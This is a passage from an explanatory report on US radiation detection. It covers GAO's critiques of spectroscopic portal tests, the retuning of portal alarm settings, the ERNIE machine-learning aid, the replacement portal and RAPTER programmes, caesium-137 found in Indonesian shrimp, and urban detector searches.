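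The formal tests were unfairly hard on the existing equipment because they left out a step in customs procedure, which requires officers to send unclear or alarming handheld results to the agency's scientists. The tests therefore compared the new portals with a handheld identifier alone, rather than with the combination of identifier, officer and laboratory used in practice.

In November 2006, laboratory experts at the Energy Department asked for more demanding test materials, but the office said it could not get them before the certification deadline.

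The office did arrange some blind tests, in which Sandia National Laboratories, part of the Energy Department, ran 12 combinations of material without telling the manufacturers or the test operators what was in the containers. GAO had reservations about these tests too, because some of the same nuclear materials were also used to calibrate the portals each day, and because the office had not asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology how many runs the tests needed.

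Sandia's conclusion that the office's assessment "was not biased" does not contradict GAO, because the two checked different things. Sandia found that the reported results matched the recorded data and saw no sign that anyone had manipulated them. GAO objected to the choice of test items and procedures. Sandia's finding therefore clears the testers of misconduct, but it does not make the results of a rehearsed test a good guide to performance at a port.

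### What a few test runs can show

The office ran a second group of tests in Nevada, called Phase 3, to help the manufacturers improve their software. It tested each situation only 1 to 10 times, compared with 15 to 60 times in the main tests, so that it could cover many of them. Its plan ruled out using the results to support a purchase, but in September 2007 the office's director told Congress that the results would help inform the Secretary's decision.

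In a favourable report on these tests, the office wrote that the portals detected low levels of radiation at least as well as the plastic ones, that the three manufacturers' portals were nearly always "statistically indistinguishable", and that the handheld identifiers performed poorly by comparison.

GAO examined the report in September 2008 and objected to its use of single percentages. One portal had identified a type of source in 50 per cent of runs, but because there were few runs, its true success rate could have been from about 15 to 85 per cent. The report's graphs showed these ranges, but the text and executive summary mostly omitted them. In one comparison, a new portal succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and the handhelds about 10 per cent, but for three of the five types of source the difference may have been due to chance.

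Even a perfect score proves little in a short test. If a portal identifies a source with probability p each time, the chance that it succeeds in all of n runs is pⁿ. A portal that works only 60 per cent of the time will get five out of five about 8 per cent of the time, since 0.6⁵ is about 0.08. The lowest success rate that would still produce a perfect score at least one time in 20 is:

p_min = 0.05^(1/n)

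| Runs, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55 per cent |
| 10 | 74 per cent |
| 15 | 82 per cent |
| 60 | 95 per cent |

(GAO gave a rounder figure of about 60 per cent for five runs.) The same reasoning undermines the phrase "statistically indistinguishable". Portals of quite different quality will often produce statistically indistinguishable results in a short test, so the phrase may mean only that the test was too short.

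Homeland Security "strongly" disagreed. In its letter to GAO, the department pointed out that the report had explained the small number of runs on its second page, and argued that repeating the explanation throughout would be "unnecessary and tedious". It defended using the results, saying that ignoring them would have led to accusations of "cherry-picking". It also described its testing as the most comprehensive ever conducted on radiation detection equipment.

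The department had a point about ignoring data, since a decision-maker may reasonably consider weak evidence along with strong, giving more weight to the larger tests. GAO agreed that the Secretary should consider every result in its proper context. The argument about tedium is less convincing, because a Secretary deciding on a billion-dollar purchase is more likely to read the summary than the graphs. Replacing "50 per cent" with "between 15 and 85 per cent" would have added three words. Because the test report was classified, the public could learn of the ranges only through the auditors.

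### At the ports

In 2008 the office did not let the manufacturers help run the Nevada tests, and both GAO and the Research Council's committee found the tests more rigorous than the previous round. GAO later closed its 2006 recommendation on realistic testing as implemented.

Customs then installed the portals at land crossings in Detroit and Laredo and at seaports in Long Beach and New York. It kept its existing portals running alongside them so that a failure would not let cargo through unscreened. The first trial began in late January 2009 and lasted about two weeks. The new portals were meant to reduce the number of inspections officers had to do, but they sent more trucks to secondary inspection than the old ones did.

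In a second trial in July and August, after a software revision, the portals cut referrals by about 70 per cent, short of the required 80. Most of the remaining referrals were false alarms for material usable in a nuclear weapon. After such an alarm, officers must search the load thoroughly before releasing it, so the reduction saved less work than it would have if the remaining referrals had been ordinary ones.

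Counting referrals overstates the time saved, because false reports of nuclear material take longer than other referrals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old portals refer 100 trucks and each takes 20 minutes, for a total of 2,000 minutes. The new portals refer 30, of which 16 are false reports of nuclear material that take an hour each. The other 14 still take 20 minutes each, so the total is 1,240 minutes. Referrals fall by 70 per cent, but inspection time falls by only 38 per cent. If each false report took two hours, the new portals would make slightly more work than the old.

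Customs officials also worried that repeated false alarms for weapon materials would lead officers to doubt these alarms, which should not be treated as routine. The office planned to make the software less sensitive to these materials, so GAO was unsure how much of the improvement in detection would remain.

During the same trial, a portal shut down without alerting the officer that it had stopped screening. Finding such faults is one of the main reasons for field testing.

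The office's acting director told the Senate in February 2010 that the department would drop primary scanning and pursue the portals only for secondary inspection. He wrote that results to that point met the secondary criteria by wide margins, and that the reduced plan would cost about $350 million instead of the original $2 billion to $3 billion.

### A cheaper rival

The Research Council's committee sent its final report to the department in October 2010, and the 2011 publication is an abridged version. The committee agreed that the portals were not good enough for primary scanning. It also criticised the single score that the office had used to summarise their performance in its cost-benefit analysis.

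To get that score, the office had pooled all the runs with a given source, easy cases and hard ones, so the result depended partly on how many times it had run each case. In the committee's example, which used made-up data, pooling the runs gave a score of 65 per cent and averaging each case first gave 71 per cent, with no change in the detector. The committee thought neither number was useful, because neither shows in which cases the two systems differ.

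The office had also given zero weight to one threat on which the old and new equipment did equally well, reasoning that it did not help to choose between them. Leaving it out exaggerates the difference. If one system is 40 percentage points better on a threat that makes up 5 per cent of smuggling attempts, and the two are equal on the other 95 per cent, the better system's overall advantage is two points rather than 40.

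The committee's most awkward finding for the programme was that other software did much better than the software built into the existing handheld identifiers. In 2009 the committee had suggested trying better software on these instruments, because some of the new portals' advantage came from software. The office sent Sandia spectra that customs officers had recorded with the handhelds during the 2008 tests, and Sandia ran them through its own identification program. In some cases this program also did better than the new portals, although most of those differences were within the margin of error, and in other cases it did worse.

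Homeland Security already owned the software. A current handheld cost about $27,000 over its life, and the office expected the next generation to cost about $40,000. The committee reasoned that if the software closed even half of the gap, it would be a better use of money than the portals. However, somebody still had to prepare each file by hand, and officers under observation had probably used the instruments more carefully than their colleagues at a busy port would. The committee thought the remaining work would be neither expensive nor slow, and wanted the office to include the option in its analysis. The office had left it out, asserting that handhelds were unsuitable for checking containers from the outside.

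The expensive portal was compared with an ageing handheld that had a different detector and different software, and the effects of both differences were credited to the portal. A new system should therefore be compared with the best version of the old one that the same buyer could afford.

### The cancellation

Customs held the third field trial, which covered only secondary inspection, in October and November 2010. The portals failed 6 of the 10 criteria. Sometimes they did not start in the morning or did not run for a full day, and direct sunlight interfered with them at certain hours. They also raised so many false alarms for possible hidden nuclear material that trucks backed up and customs sometimes had to suspend the test.

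On 3 October 2011 Secretary Janet Napolitano wrote to the congressional committees that she was cancelling the programme. The department later explained the decision in a letter to GAO, saying that the design specification assumed trucks would pass through secondary inspection more slowly than they did, and that commercial portals with similar abilities had come on the market since the programme began.

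GAO reviewed the decision in May 2013 and credited the department for making it, but found little documentation of the reasoning. The detection office could not produce any analysis supporting the claim that officers were unable to hold trucks to the required speed, and its acting director had testified that truck weigh stations could do so. Before the trial, the office had chosen one of the portal's settings for secondary inspection, but afterwards it preferred the other. The choice of setting may therefore have made the portals look somewhat worse in the trial than they were, but it would not explain why a machine failed to switch on.

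GAO's review gives the planned sums but not the total the government had spent by the time it stopped. The department had bought 36 portals in a first small production run. Three years after the cancellation, according to Defense Daily, they were in use for operations and for research at universities and national laboratories. GAO told Congress in 2010 that the project had distracted the office from its wider job of building up the country's detection system.

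### Lessons for testing identification software

In November 2012 the detection office and customs wrote a joint review with 32 lessons. The office had not intended to write one, but the department's management ordered it. Officials could not show GAO a similar review for any other cancelled programme in the department.

The review recommended involving the agency that will use the equipment in choosing the supplier, and settling that agency's needs before development starts. Customs officials had known from the beginning how fast trucks move and how a false report of nuclear material affects a port. They had also told GAO that the existing system took up a lot of officers' time but did not significantly slow trade. If the office had taken that view seriously early on, it would at least have asked how much the problem was worth solving.

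Another lesson is to set a point at which the software must stop changing, and to repeat earlier tests after each fix. The manufacturers revised the portals' software between trials, and a good score for one version does not guarantee a good score for the next. An update that clears more granite may also clear material that should be stopped. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory had a tool that could help by running recorded measurements through the revised analysis, without new truck runs. The tool worked less well across manufacturers because, although the contract required a standard data format, at least one company's software relied on information that the standard files left out.

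At a working port, testers can count needless alarms under real conditions, but almost no real threats come through to be detected. They can use real nuclear material at a test site, but only with a small selection of cargo. One compromise is to add the recorded spectrum of a threat to the recorded spectra of thousands of ordinary trucks and see whether the software finds it. GAO considered this inferior to tests with real material, though it later urged the office to finish such studies before any certification. The committee wanted a more ambitious approach in which computer models would predict how a detector would perform and physical tests would check the predictions, since nobody can test every combination of source and cargo.

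The office gave Sandia nearly 1,200 files recorded at a real port in 2005, and the program reported nuclear material with high confidence in a small number of them. These may have been false alarms, but nobody could check because the office and customs had not kept the measurements together with the shipping records of what was in the trucks.

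## New alarm settings, machine learning and replacement portals, 2012 to 2026

After the government cancelled the spectroscopic portals in 2011, American ports kept using their plastic portals, which still raised nuisance alarms. Over the next 15 years, the government changed the settings of the existing portals, added machine learning to some of them and began buying new ones. According to published figures, the changes to the old portals greatly reduced nuisance alarms. The new portals ran more than three years late, and in tests they raised more nuisance alarms than the portals already in use.

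### Tuning each portal to its own traffic

The Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory installed the portals for customs and recalibrates each one every year. Around 2012, the laboratory and customs began a project called Revised Operational Settings to reduce needless alarms from the same equipment. Until then, according to the laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), technicians had typically given every portal universal settings, which relied mainly on the total amount of radiation. A portal at a port that imports a lot of tile would thus have had much the same settings as one at a port that rarely imports any.

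The project tailored the settings to each portal, based on the machine's characteristics and the kind of cargo that went through it. Analysts also gave more weight to alarm rules that take energy into account. Plastic panels measure energy crudely, but well enough for this purpose. Two loads that raise the total count by the same amount may differ in how the extra counts divide between low and high energies. A rule that uses this difference can pass some harmless loads that a rule based on the total alone would stop.

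For each portal, the laboratory's analysts worked out what several alternative settings would achieve and presented them to customs, which picked one. Technicians then entered the choice at the next annual calibration. Customs, whose officers had to deal with the alarms, thus decided how to weigh fewer alarms against everything else the portal had to do.

Customs started using the new settings in April 2014. By January 2016 they were in place at the top 26 seaports, at 16 land crossings and on all mobile portals. Alarms had fallen by an average of 78 per cent at the seaports and 44 per cent at the land crossings. PNNL put the total reduction at more than 230,000 alarms a year, which saved over 57,000 hours of processing and let customs move 88 officers to other work. It also expected savings of $55 million over ten years because ports would need fewer portals in secondary inspection.

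These figures imply that each avoided alarm saved about 15 minutes, somewhat less than the 20 minutes GAO had found at a busy land crossing ten years earlier. At 1,800 hours a year per officer, 57,000 hours accounts for only about 32 of the 88 officers. One likely reason for the difference is that an inspection post needs an officer even when no truck is waiting, so closing a post frees more time than the inspections took.

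PNNL did not explain why seaports benefited more than land crossings. Part of the reason may be that patients given radioactive drugs cause many of the alarms at some land crossings, and settings that discount natural material would do little to reduce those alarms.

If the averages apply to the totals, the affected sites still had at least 65,000 alarms a year after the change, down from somewhere between 295,000 and 523,000. Provided that the portals caught as many threats as before, an alarm at a seaport would be about four and a half times as likely to be real. With the hypothetical one-in-a-million base rate used earlier, there would still be thousands of harmless alarms for each real one.

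Outsiders cannot check whether the portals caught as many threats with the new settings. PNNL wrote that they "now better detect radiological threats" but gave figures only for alarms, hours and money. The omission is understandable, because publishing detection rates could help smugglers. Still, PNNL had designed the settings and customs had paid for them, and making a portal less sensitive would also have reduced its alarms. GAO's 2016 review of the fleet also described the upgraded portals as better at telling threats from natural material, but GAO had relied on documents and interviews with officials and had not tested the portals.

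During the debate over the spectroscopic portals, the detection office expected only small gains from tuning the old ones. The gains turned out to be large, at least for nuisance alarms, and customs achieved them without new construction.

### ERNIE, a machine-learning aid for portal alarms

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, also part of the Energy Department, worked on a more ambitious change to the same portals. Its project, Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation (ERNIE), kept the plastic panels and used machine learning to interpret their readings.

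Dueno Ortiz, Jacomb-Hood and colleagues called ERNIE a "decision support system" in an early public description, the internship report *User Interface Design and Development* (2013). Such software organises information and suggests what to do, but a person makes the decision. Carnegie Mellon University, PNNL and the US Department of Transportation were also working on the project.

The report describes a four-step process. The input is the portal's measurement of a passing vehicle, typically from four plastic detectors and a set of sensors that register when a vehicle is present. The software then extracts features, numbers that summarise the measurement. One could be the length of the stretch over which the count stays high, since a trailer full of tile raises the count from end to end. Next, a machine-learning model evaluates the features using patterns learned from many earlier examples.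 The output is a recommended action.

An ordinary alarm rule compares one or a few quantities with fixed levels. A machine-learning model can weigh many quantities together, and developers can train it on real traffic. It might learn that a certain combination of features nearly always comes from a harmless load, even though no single feature is enough to show this.

Dueno Ortiz and colleagues spent much of the internship making the tool usable at a port. They revised the officer's screen at least 12 times to satisfy the agencies involved. They also began translating the code from MATLAB, a research program that is awkward to install on port computers, into Java, a more portable language. In their demonstration, the program processed one scan after another and displayed supporting information whenever it raised an alarm.

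Three years later, ERNIE was still only collecting data at the port of Tacoma, in Washington State, and officers did not yet act on its results. Fotion (2016) reported this in *Optimizing the Performance of Radionuclide Identification Software*, after another Livermore internship. Such a silent trial lets developers test the software on real traffic at no risk to the port. Like the trials of the spectroscopic portals at working ports, it reveals little about missed threats.

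Fotion understood ERNIE's purpose as naming the isotope, so that officers could tell a shipment of bananas from a possible weapon. That is difficult with plastic panels, which show no useful peaks. LLNL's *Lab technologies continue to protect the nation against explosives* (2021) later made a more modest claim, describing ERNIE as a machine-learning algorithm that uses data from existing portals to detect threats better and reduce false alarms. Deciding which loads are worth stopping is easier than naming what is in them, and it is the task that matters most in a primary scan.

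Fotion also pointed out that developers have to balance fewer needless searches against fewer missed loads when they tune such software. Better software can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, but the right balance still depends on the base rate and the harm of a miss.

### What is public about ERNIE's results

Livermore reported in 2021 that ERNIE had "helped dramatically reduce impact on border agents", but gave no figures. GAO gathered more specific evidence in interviews for a 2022 audit, which the trade publication HSToday recounted. Customs officials told the auditors that research by the Energy Department and a university partner had produced new machine-learning software for portals. Customs had added it to at least 60 seaport portals, about 4 per cent of the fleet, and planned to extend it to land borders. Nuisance alarms had fallen tenfold at one of the seaports.

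HSToday did not name the software. ERNIE fits the description, because Livermore belongs to the Energy Department and Carnegie Mellon is a university, but identifying the software as ERNIE is an inference. Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning group, the Auton Lab, lists ERNIE under "Impact" on its website.

If a tenfold reduction came on top of the new settings, software changes alone would have removed about 98 per cent of the nuisance alarms from a portal built in the early 2000s. A seaport that originally had 100 nuisance alarms a day would have 22 after the average reduction from the settings, and about two after the further tenfold cut. Other ports may have gained less, because this calculation combines an average over many ports with a result from one port, and officials asked for an example tend to pick a good one.

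If the software were only "decision support", advising officers about alarms, they would resolve alarms faster but the number of alarms would stay the same. The tenfold drop in nuisance alarms suggests that the software helps determine whether an alarm sounds at all. In that case, officers never see the loads it passes and cannot disagree. The public descriptions do not make clear which arrangement customs uses.

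They also do not give the rate at which the software clears loads it should have stopped, the tests it had to pass before customs relied on it, or the rules for retraining it when trade changes. The department's published inventory of its AI systems covers only uses that are neither classified nor sensitive (DHS, 2025), so it is a poor guide to border software whose weaknesses smugglers could exploit.

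### The plan for 99 per cent fewer nuisance alarms

In fiscal years 2014 and 2015, as some portals neared the end of their expected 13-year service life, the Department of Homeland Security began planning to replace the whole fleet. But nearly all of the portals still worked as of September 2016, and studies indicated that with maintenance and spare parts they could run until at least 2030.

The department still planned to replace portals, but to save labour, since their age no longer justified it. Along the northern border, it planned to swap about 120 portals that could not take the new settings for ones from its own stock that could. Then, in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, it would install between 150 and 250 improved commercial monitors at selected busy ports. According to GAO, the department's goal was 99 per cent fewer nuisance alarms.

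Such a large reduction was meant to make remote operation possible, so that officers could do other work until an alarm sounded instead of waiting beside the portals. At some of the busiest ports even the retuned portals raised too many alarms for this. If the 99 per cent is measured from the original portals, the seaport with 100 nuisance alarms a day would have 22 with the new settings and one with a new monitor. An officer could leave the post with one alarm a day, but hardly with 22, which is about one an hour. Kalpesh Patel, an official in the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which had taken over the detection office's work, also gave remote operation as the reason when he spoke to Defense Daily in 2018.

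The purchase was behind schedule by then. A Swiss manufacturer, Arktis Detection Systems, had protested after the department judged its bid uncompetitive, and GAO, which rules on such disputes, rejected the protest on 10 August 2018. In September CWMD awarded contracts worth up to $291.4 million in total to L3 Technologies, Leidos and Smiths Detection. Defense Daily reported that CWMD was buying three systems from each company.

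Tests of the new monitors from December 2019 to February 2020 revealed deficiencies that needed more than 100 corrective actions. In November 2021 the department nevertheless ordered 110 monitors for land crossings from Smiths Detection, to be delivered between December 2021 and May 2023, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Radiation Portal Monitors From Smiths Detection* (2021). That was about half of the 216 that CWMD intended to deploy.

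Five months after the order, GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reported that the programme was more than three years late and that the monitors under test had higher nuisance alarm rates than those in use at ports. Cutting such alarms was a key goal of the purchase, and customs officials told the auditors that deploying monitors with a higher rate would be unacceptable. GAO did not publicly tie the problem to a particular manufacturer, so the 110 monitors may have been better or worse than the others. At the time, CWMD expected to finish between January and March 2024.

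### How the promised gain disappeared

CWMD publicly blamed the delay on the bid protest and a government shutdown, as well as the deficiencies found in testing. Customs officials added that the specification required the monitors to detect some threats that customs considered improbable. Testers can use real samples of readily available materials, but they needed special, complex software for the improbable threats, and fixing errors in it lengthened the schedule.

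The same officials believed that these requirements also caused many of the nuisance alarms. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a monitor checks each truck for k kinds of threat, and each check has a small chance f of wrongly matching a harmless load. If the checks are independent of one another, the chance that a harmless truck sets off at least one of them is:

P(needless alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

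Suppose, as an invented example, that f is 0.1 per cent. A monitor that looks for five likely kinds of threat stops about 0.5 per cent of harmless trucks, or 5,000 per million. Adding ten unlikely kinds to the specification raises that to about 15,000 per million. If those ten kinds make up one smuggling attempt in a hundred, the share of attempts that the monitor can catch rises by one percentage point at most. In practice, needless alarms would probably rise by less, because a load of granite that confuses one check may confuse several.

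The requirement could still be justified, because an improbable threat can also be the most harmful one. But customs and CWMD evidently disagreed about how improbable a threat could be and still warrant a requirement, and the specification did not settle the matter. Customs and the detection office had a similar disagreement over the cancelled spectroscopic portals. GAO presented the explanation as what customs officials believed, and the public account does not include CWMD's response.

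The standard of comparison had also risen since the department made its plans in 2016. The department had expected the new monitors to outperform even the portals with revised settings, so those settings cannot explain the disappointing results. But the plans did not mention the machine-learning software installed on at least 60 portals. A new monitor that would have compared well with the fleet of 2016 might look poor beside the best portals of 2022. How much this contributed is unknown, but it was not the only problem, because customs officials also said that the new monitors had higher nuisance alarm rates than originally planned.

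Passing an acceptance test would not guarantee that a portal kept performing well, because traffic and equipment change. In the same month as GAO's audit, the DHS inspector general's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022) examined the existing fleet and concluded that customs and CWMD were not making sure that the portals still had the capabilities needed. It recommended regular analysis of the portals' performance in operation.

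The Energy Department has done this kind of analysis on portals that the United States supplied to other countries. *Operationally Focused Data Analytics* (Kuhn, Peña and colleagues, 2023) used records from the central alarm stations at more than 15 seaports, airports and border crossings. Those stations keep both the sensor measurements and what operators entered when they handled each alarm. Examining the two together helps analysts tell whether a site needs different equipment or better training. The spectroscopic programme had lacked such linked records.

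Homeland Security agreed with GAO's recommendation to reassess its strategy for buying the monitors. CWMD then decided not to pursue a planned second phase, but continued to buy monitors in the phase under way and to work on their nuisance alarms. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, which does not mean that the monitors reached an acceptable alarm rate. GAO's closing note gives neither their alarm rate nor the number delivered.

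### RAPTER and the idea of replaceable software

While buying commercial monitors for the busiest ports, the department was designing a successor for the whole fleet. The owner of a portal made by a single manufacturer tends to depend on that company for improvements. The new design would divide the portal into modules that communicate through a common, government-controlled interface, so that the department could buy each module from whichever company made the best one.

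The department presented the idea to companies at PNNL in August 2018 under the name RPM (radiation portal monitor) Open Systems Architecture. Defense Daily reported at the time that the design had one module for the radiation detectors, another for the sensors that register a vehicle, a third to analyse the measurements, and a fourth to control the traffic lights and other devices. The department expected to need about 1,000 sets within five years of signing a contract, and it planned to ask for proposals around late 2019.

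Separating the analysis module would allow a new alarm algorithm to be installed without replacing the detectors. It would also make algorithms easier to compare than they had been in the spectroscopic programme, since two companies' programs could process the same recorded truck scans. The drawback would be more frequent testing, because each new algorithm would need its own tests.

By 2020 the project had been renamed Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement and Replacement, or RAPTER. DHS's *RFI for Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement & Replacement (RAPTER) Program* (2021), a request for industry comments dated 12 January 2021, described it as the long-term plan to renew all of the roughly 1,400 portals. The purchase of commercial monitors was only meant to add to the stock. The department wanted portals that would detect threats as well as possible with few nuisance and false alarms,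 work remotely and check their own condition. Such self-checks would have helped with faults like the silent shutdown of a spectroscopic portal in 2009.

Sandia National Laboratories, which wrote the interface specification with PNNL, had already built a working prototype, which it set up for testing at a PNNL laboratory. In Sandia's *Redesigning radiation monitors at U.S. ports*, the physicist Will Johnson said the design would allow upgrades as new technology or new threats appeared. The portals would run the most advanced alarm algorithms available and collect data for developing better ones.

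CWMD then told companies in a short notice that RAPTER "has been halted" and that it would inform them if the programme restarted. It gave no reason. The notice, which HSToday reproduced in *DHS CWMD Suspends Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement and Replacement (RAPTER) Program*, is undated, but other records show that RAPTER was active in January 2021 and that a copy of the notice was online by May 2024.

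RAPTER may have been the second phase that CWMD dropped after GAO's audit. No public document says so, but the two match closely. In April 2022 GAO described the second phase as still in planning and said CWMD was considering an open systems architecture for it. If they are the same, the range for the halt narrows to between April 2022 and May 2024. Customs officials had told GAO that a new design might make the second phase more complicated than the first, which was already late. That may have influenced the decision, though CWMD did not say so.

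Customs had already put machine-learning software on dozens of old portals without a modular design, so its algorithms could still improve after RAPTER was stopped. But it lost a standard way to install such software, from any supplier, across the fleet.

### Caesium-137 in Indonesian shrimp

In the summer of 2025, US Customs and Border Protection detected caesium-137 in shipping containers at the ports of Los Angeles, Houston, Savannah and Miami. The containers carried frozen shrimp from an Indonesian company, PT Bahari Makmur Sejati, which trades as BMS Foods. Customs alerted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates seafood. According to Quality Assurance Magazine, which cited the agency's statement, the FDA took several samples and confirmed caesium-137 in one, of breaded shrimp. The authorities refused entry to every container that had set off an alert.

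The FDA credits customs with the detection but does not say whether a handheld identifier, a spectroscopic portal or an analysis by specialists identified the isotope. The case is therefore evidence that the screening system as a whole identified the isotope correctly, but not necessarily that its software did.

The caesium-137 identification indicated that something had gone wrong before the shrimp were loaded, because natural radioactivity in the cargo cannot account for that isotope. If officers had seen potassium-40 instead, they could have attributed the alarm to the potassium that all food contains, and the containers might have been released, as happens after thousands of nuisance alarms.

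Identifying the isotope did not show how the shrimp had been contaminated. An identifier would display the same name for them as for the Belarusian blueberries, where the likely source was fallout in forest soil. In Indonesia, the suspected source was industrial. An IAEA spokesman said the caesium might have come from a metal-melting plant on the same industrial site or from scrap dumped elsewhere on it, according to *Radioactive Contamination Suspected in Recalled Frozen Shrimp*. The "industrial" category, misleading for the blueberries, would have been roughly right here.

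The Jakarta Post's *US flags Indonesian shrimps over radiation concerns* (2025) reported that on 19 August the FDA advised consumers and shops to "not eat, sell or serve" certain shrimp from the company. The FDA also put the company on an import alert, which allows officials to detain its shipments without examining them first, whether or not a portal raises an alarm.

FDA (2025) reported that the caesium level in the shrimp sample was far below the level at which the agency normally intervenes. The FDA acted because eating such food over a long period could add to a person's radiation exposure, and because the shrimp appeared to have been prepared or stored in insanitary conditions. Because of the suspected insanitary conditions, the recalls also covered shrimp from shipments that had not set off an alert. The FDA had found no contamination in any product on sale, and it stated that nothing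 that had tested positive or set off an alert had entered American commerce.

A shipment of cloves from another Indonesian company, PT Natural Java Spice, then triggered an alert. Customs notified the FDA, which confirmed caesium-137 in one sample. The level was higher than in the shrimp but below the intervention level. The agency added the company to the import alert and increased its screening of products from Indonesia.

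Two contaminated products from two companies suggested that the problem was wider than one factory. From 31 October 2025 the FDA required certificates for shrimp and spices from the island of Java and the province of Lampung on Sumatra. Congress had given the agency this power earlier, but the FDA had never used it. Indonesia's fisheries quality agency certifies the shrimp, and its food and drug agency certifies the spices. Exporters must have shipments screened and sampled before they leave, so the first radiation check now takes place in Indonesia instead of at an American port. The two named companies must also first show that they have dealt with the cause of the contamination.

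After complaints from importers and other government bodies, the FDA arranged alternative screening for containers already at sea by 13 October, which the rule's fixed start date could otherwise have blocked.

The shrimp company was still affected in December 2025, when there was another American recall. The Indonesian fisheries ministry attributed it to old stock from the August case. The ministry said the United States had by then sent back more than 400 containers, or roughly 6,000 tonnes, of frozen shrimp, according to The Jakarta Post's *US once again recalls imported Indonesian shrimp over Cs-137 findings* (2025).

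## Searching cities with mobile and worn detectors, 2006 to 2026

Police who search a city for radioactive material have only a short time to measure a source, because either the detector moves, on an officer's belt or in a vehicle, or the source moves past a fixed detector. They also have no document to compare with the reading, because nobody has declared what is in a passing van. The officers who measured the shrimp containers in port had stationary containers and papers that named the contents and the exporter.

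A short measurement makes an isotope harder to recognise. Officers can hold an identifier against a truck for a minute, but a detector on a street may be near a source for only two seconds. The longer measurement collects 30 times as many gamma rays. Random scatter grows only with the square root of time, so the signal stands out about five and a half times as clearly. Moore, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *An Application of CNNs to Time Sequenced One Dimensional Data*, wrote that most identification tools, including those for human specialists, were designed for much longer measurements. The specialists who give remote support had not yet adjusted to short ones.

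The background also changes from street to street. A border portal stays in one place, so its software can measure the background when the lane is empty. Ghawaly, Nicholson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Data for training and testing radiation detection algorithms in an urban environment* that the total count and the shape of the spectrum can both change sharply as a moving detector passes from a granite building to a concrete one. Rain also raises the count by washing the decay products of radon, a natural radioactive gas, out of the air. Ghawaly and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can make search teams complacent and so less likely to catch a real threat.

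### Three kinds of public programme

The largest American programme for local police is Securing the Cities, which the Department of Homeland Security began as a pilot in 2007. It pays for detectors in high-risk urban areas and trains the police and other local staff who use them. By 2019 five regions had spent almost $145 million, including $94.5 million on detection equipment, according to ASIS International's *GAO Recommends Nuclear Terrorism Prevention Program Assessment* (2019). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later counted 13 regions and about $300 million in awards up to fiscal year 2023.

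The department knew much less about what the money achieved. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) found that the department did not collect enough information to track whether cities spent the funds on approved purposes or to assess how well they performed. GAO's *Nuclear Terrorism Prevention* (2024) found that the department had strengthened the programme, partly by communicating more with the regions. But 17 years after the pilot began, the department still had not clearly told them how it would measure their performance and progress.

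Performance is hard to measure because, as at the border, real threats are too rare for the number of finds to show how well the searches work. Detectors and trained officers are easy to count, but those counts measure only effort. Exercises in which testers carry known sources past officers are a better measure, because they also show how people respond to an alarm.

The second kind of programme brings equipment and specialists to a particular event. Homeland Security has lent mobile sets of detectors to local agencies, and federal search teams work at events such as the Super Bowl, political conventions and presidential inaugurations. Topcoder's *Detecting Radiological Threats in Urban Areas*, the rules of a programming contest discussed below, describes how such teams move through an area in a set pattern while software alerts them. Before a temporary search, the team can measure the background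 radiation.

The third is a permanent network. In 2014 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a project called SIGMA to link large numbers of small, cheap detectors. Vehicles carry some of them, and people wear others, which send their readings through a smartphone to a central system. In a 2016 trial, volunteers carried about 1,000 detectors around a city for a day. DARPA later extended the project to chemical, biological and explosive threats. A network can combine weak readings of the same source from several detectors, but each added detector also adds nuisance alarms.

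Worn detectors are still spreading outside such networks. In October 2026 the Massachusetts Department of Fire Services announced that a federal grant was equipping 200 hazardous-materials technicians with them (*Grant Program Delivers 200 Personal Radiation Detectors to DFS Hazmat Technicians*, 2026).

### Fifteen months of roadside measurements

To plan for alarms, a city needs to know what radioactive material normally passes its detectors. Earlier estimates usually started from hospital and industry statistics, which do not show how much material passes along a road. Hoteling, Moore and colleagues (2021) measured this directly in *An analysis of gamma-ray data collected at traffic intersections in Northern Virginia*, using 19 fixed roadside sodium iodide detectors from July 2018 to October 2019. Each detector recorded a spectrum every second and sent it to a central database, where software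 flagged as anomalies any spectra that did not fit that detector's usual background.

The software marked 86,165 anomalies, but many came from faulty instruments. About 40 per cent of those in the first 30 days were sudden drops in the count, which a radioactive source cannot cause. After removing the faults, the researchers had 48,974 anomalies left, or nearly seven a day for each detector.

Analysts reviewed the first month's 7,967 events by hand and settled on labels for 3,555 of them. The team trained several machine-learning models on these labelled events, and the best models were each right about 80 per cent of the time in testing. A combination of four models then labelled the remaining anomalies.

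Ninety per cent of the anomalies fell into four classes. Three of these are medical isotopes: technetium-99m, iodine-131 and fluorine-18, which doctors use in positron emission tomography (PET) scans. The fourth is caesium-137, which construction companies use in density gauges. Each detector recorded only about one other anomaly a day. The mix partly reflects the hospitals and building sites nearby, so it would differ in another city.

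The timing of the anomalies gives some independent support for the labels, because the models used only the shape of the spectrum. Industrial isotopes appeared mostly at two times of day, as one would expect of equipment travelling to and from work sites. Detections of most medical isotopes peaked once, just after noon.

The team also drove known sources past some of the detectors. The models did well on most of them, but they had no class for one isotope that had not appeared in the first month, so they misidentified it every time. The researchers warned that the models would also misidentify any other rare source missing from the first month. This is a serious limitation for security work, where rare sources matter most.

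These figures show how hard it is to give a person a short list. Nineteen detectors at this rate produce about 130 anomalies a day, and hiding the four common classes would leave about 13, which one specialist could review. A hypothetical network of 1,000 similar detectors would produce about 7,000 a day and leave 700. (Small worn detectors catch fewer gamma rays than these large crystals, so their rate would probably be lower.)

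Hiding a whole class is also risky, because a stolen caesium gauge would be hidden along with the licensed ones. The software was least reliable on the remaining 10 per cent. Its rare labels usually had low probabilities, and a quick review by the researchers suggested that many were wrong. A short list of unusual isotopes would therefore include many mislabelled common ones, and the person reading it would soon learn to expect such errors.

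### The 2019 competition

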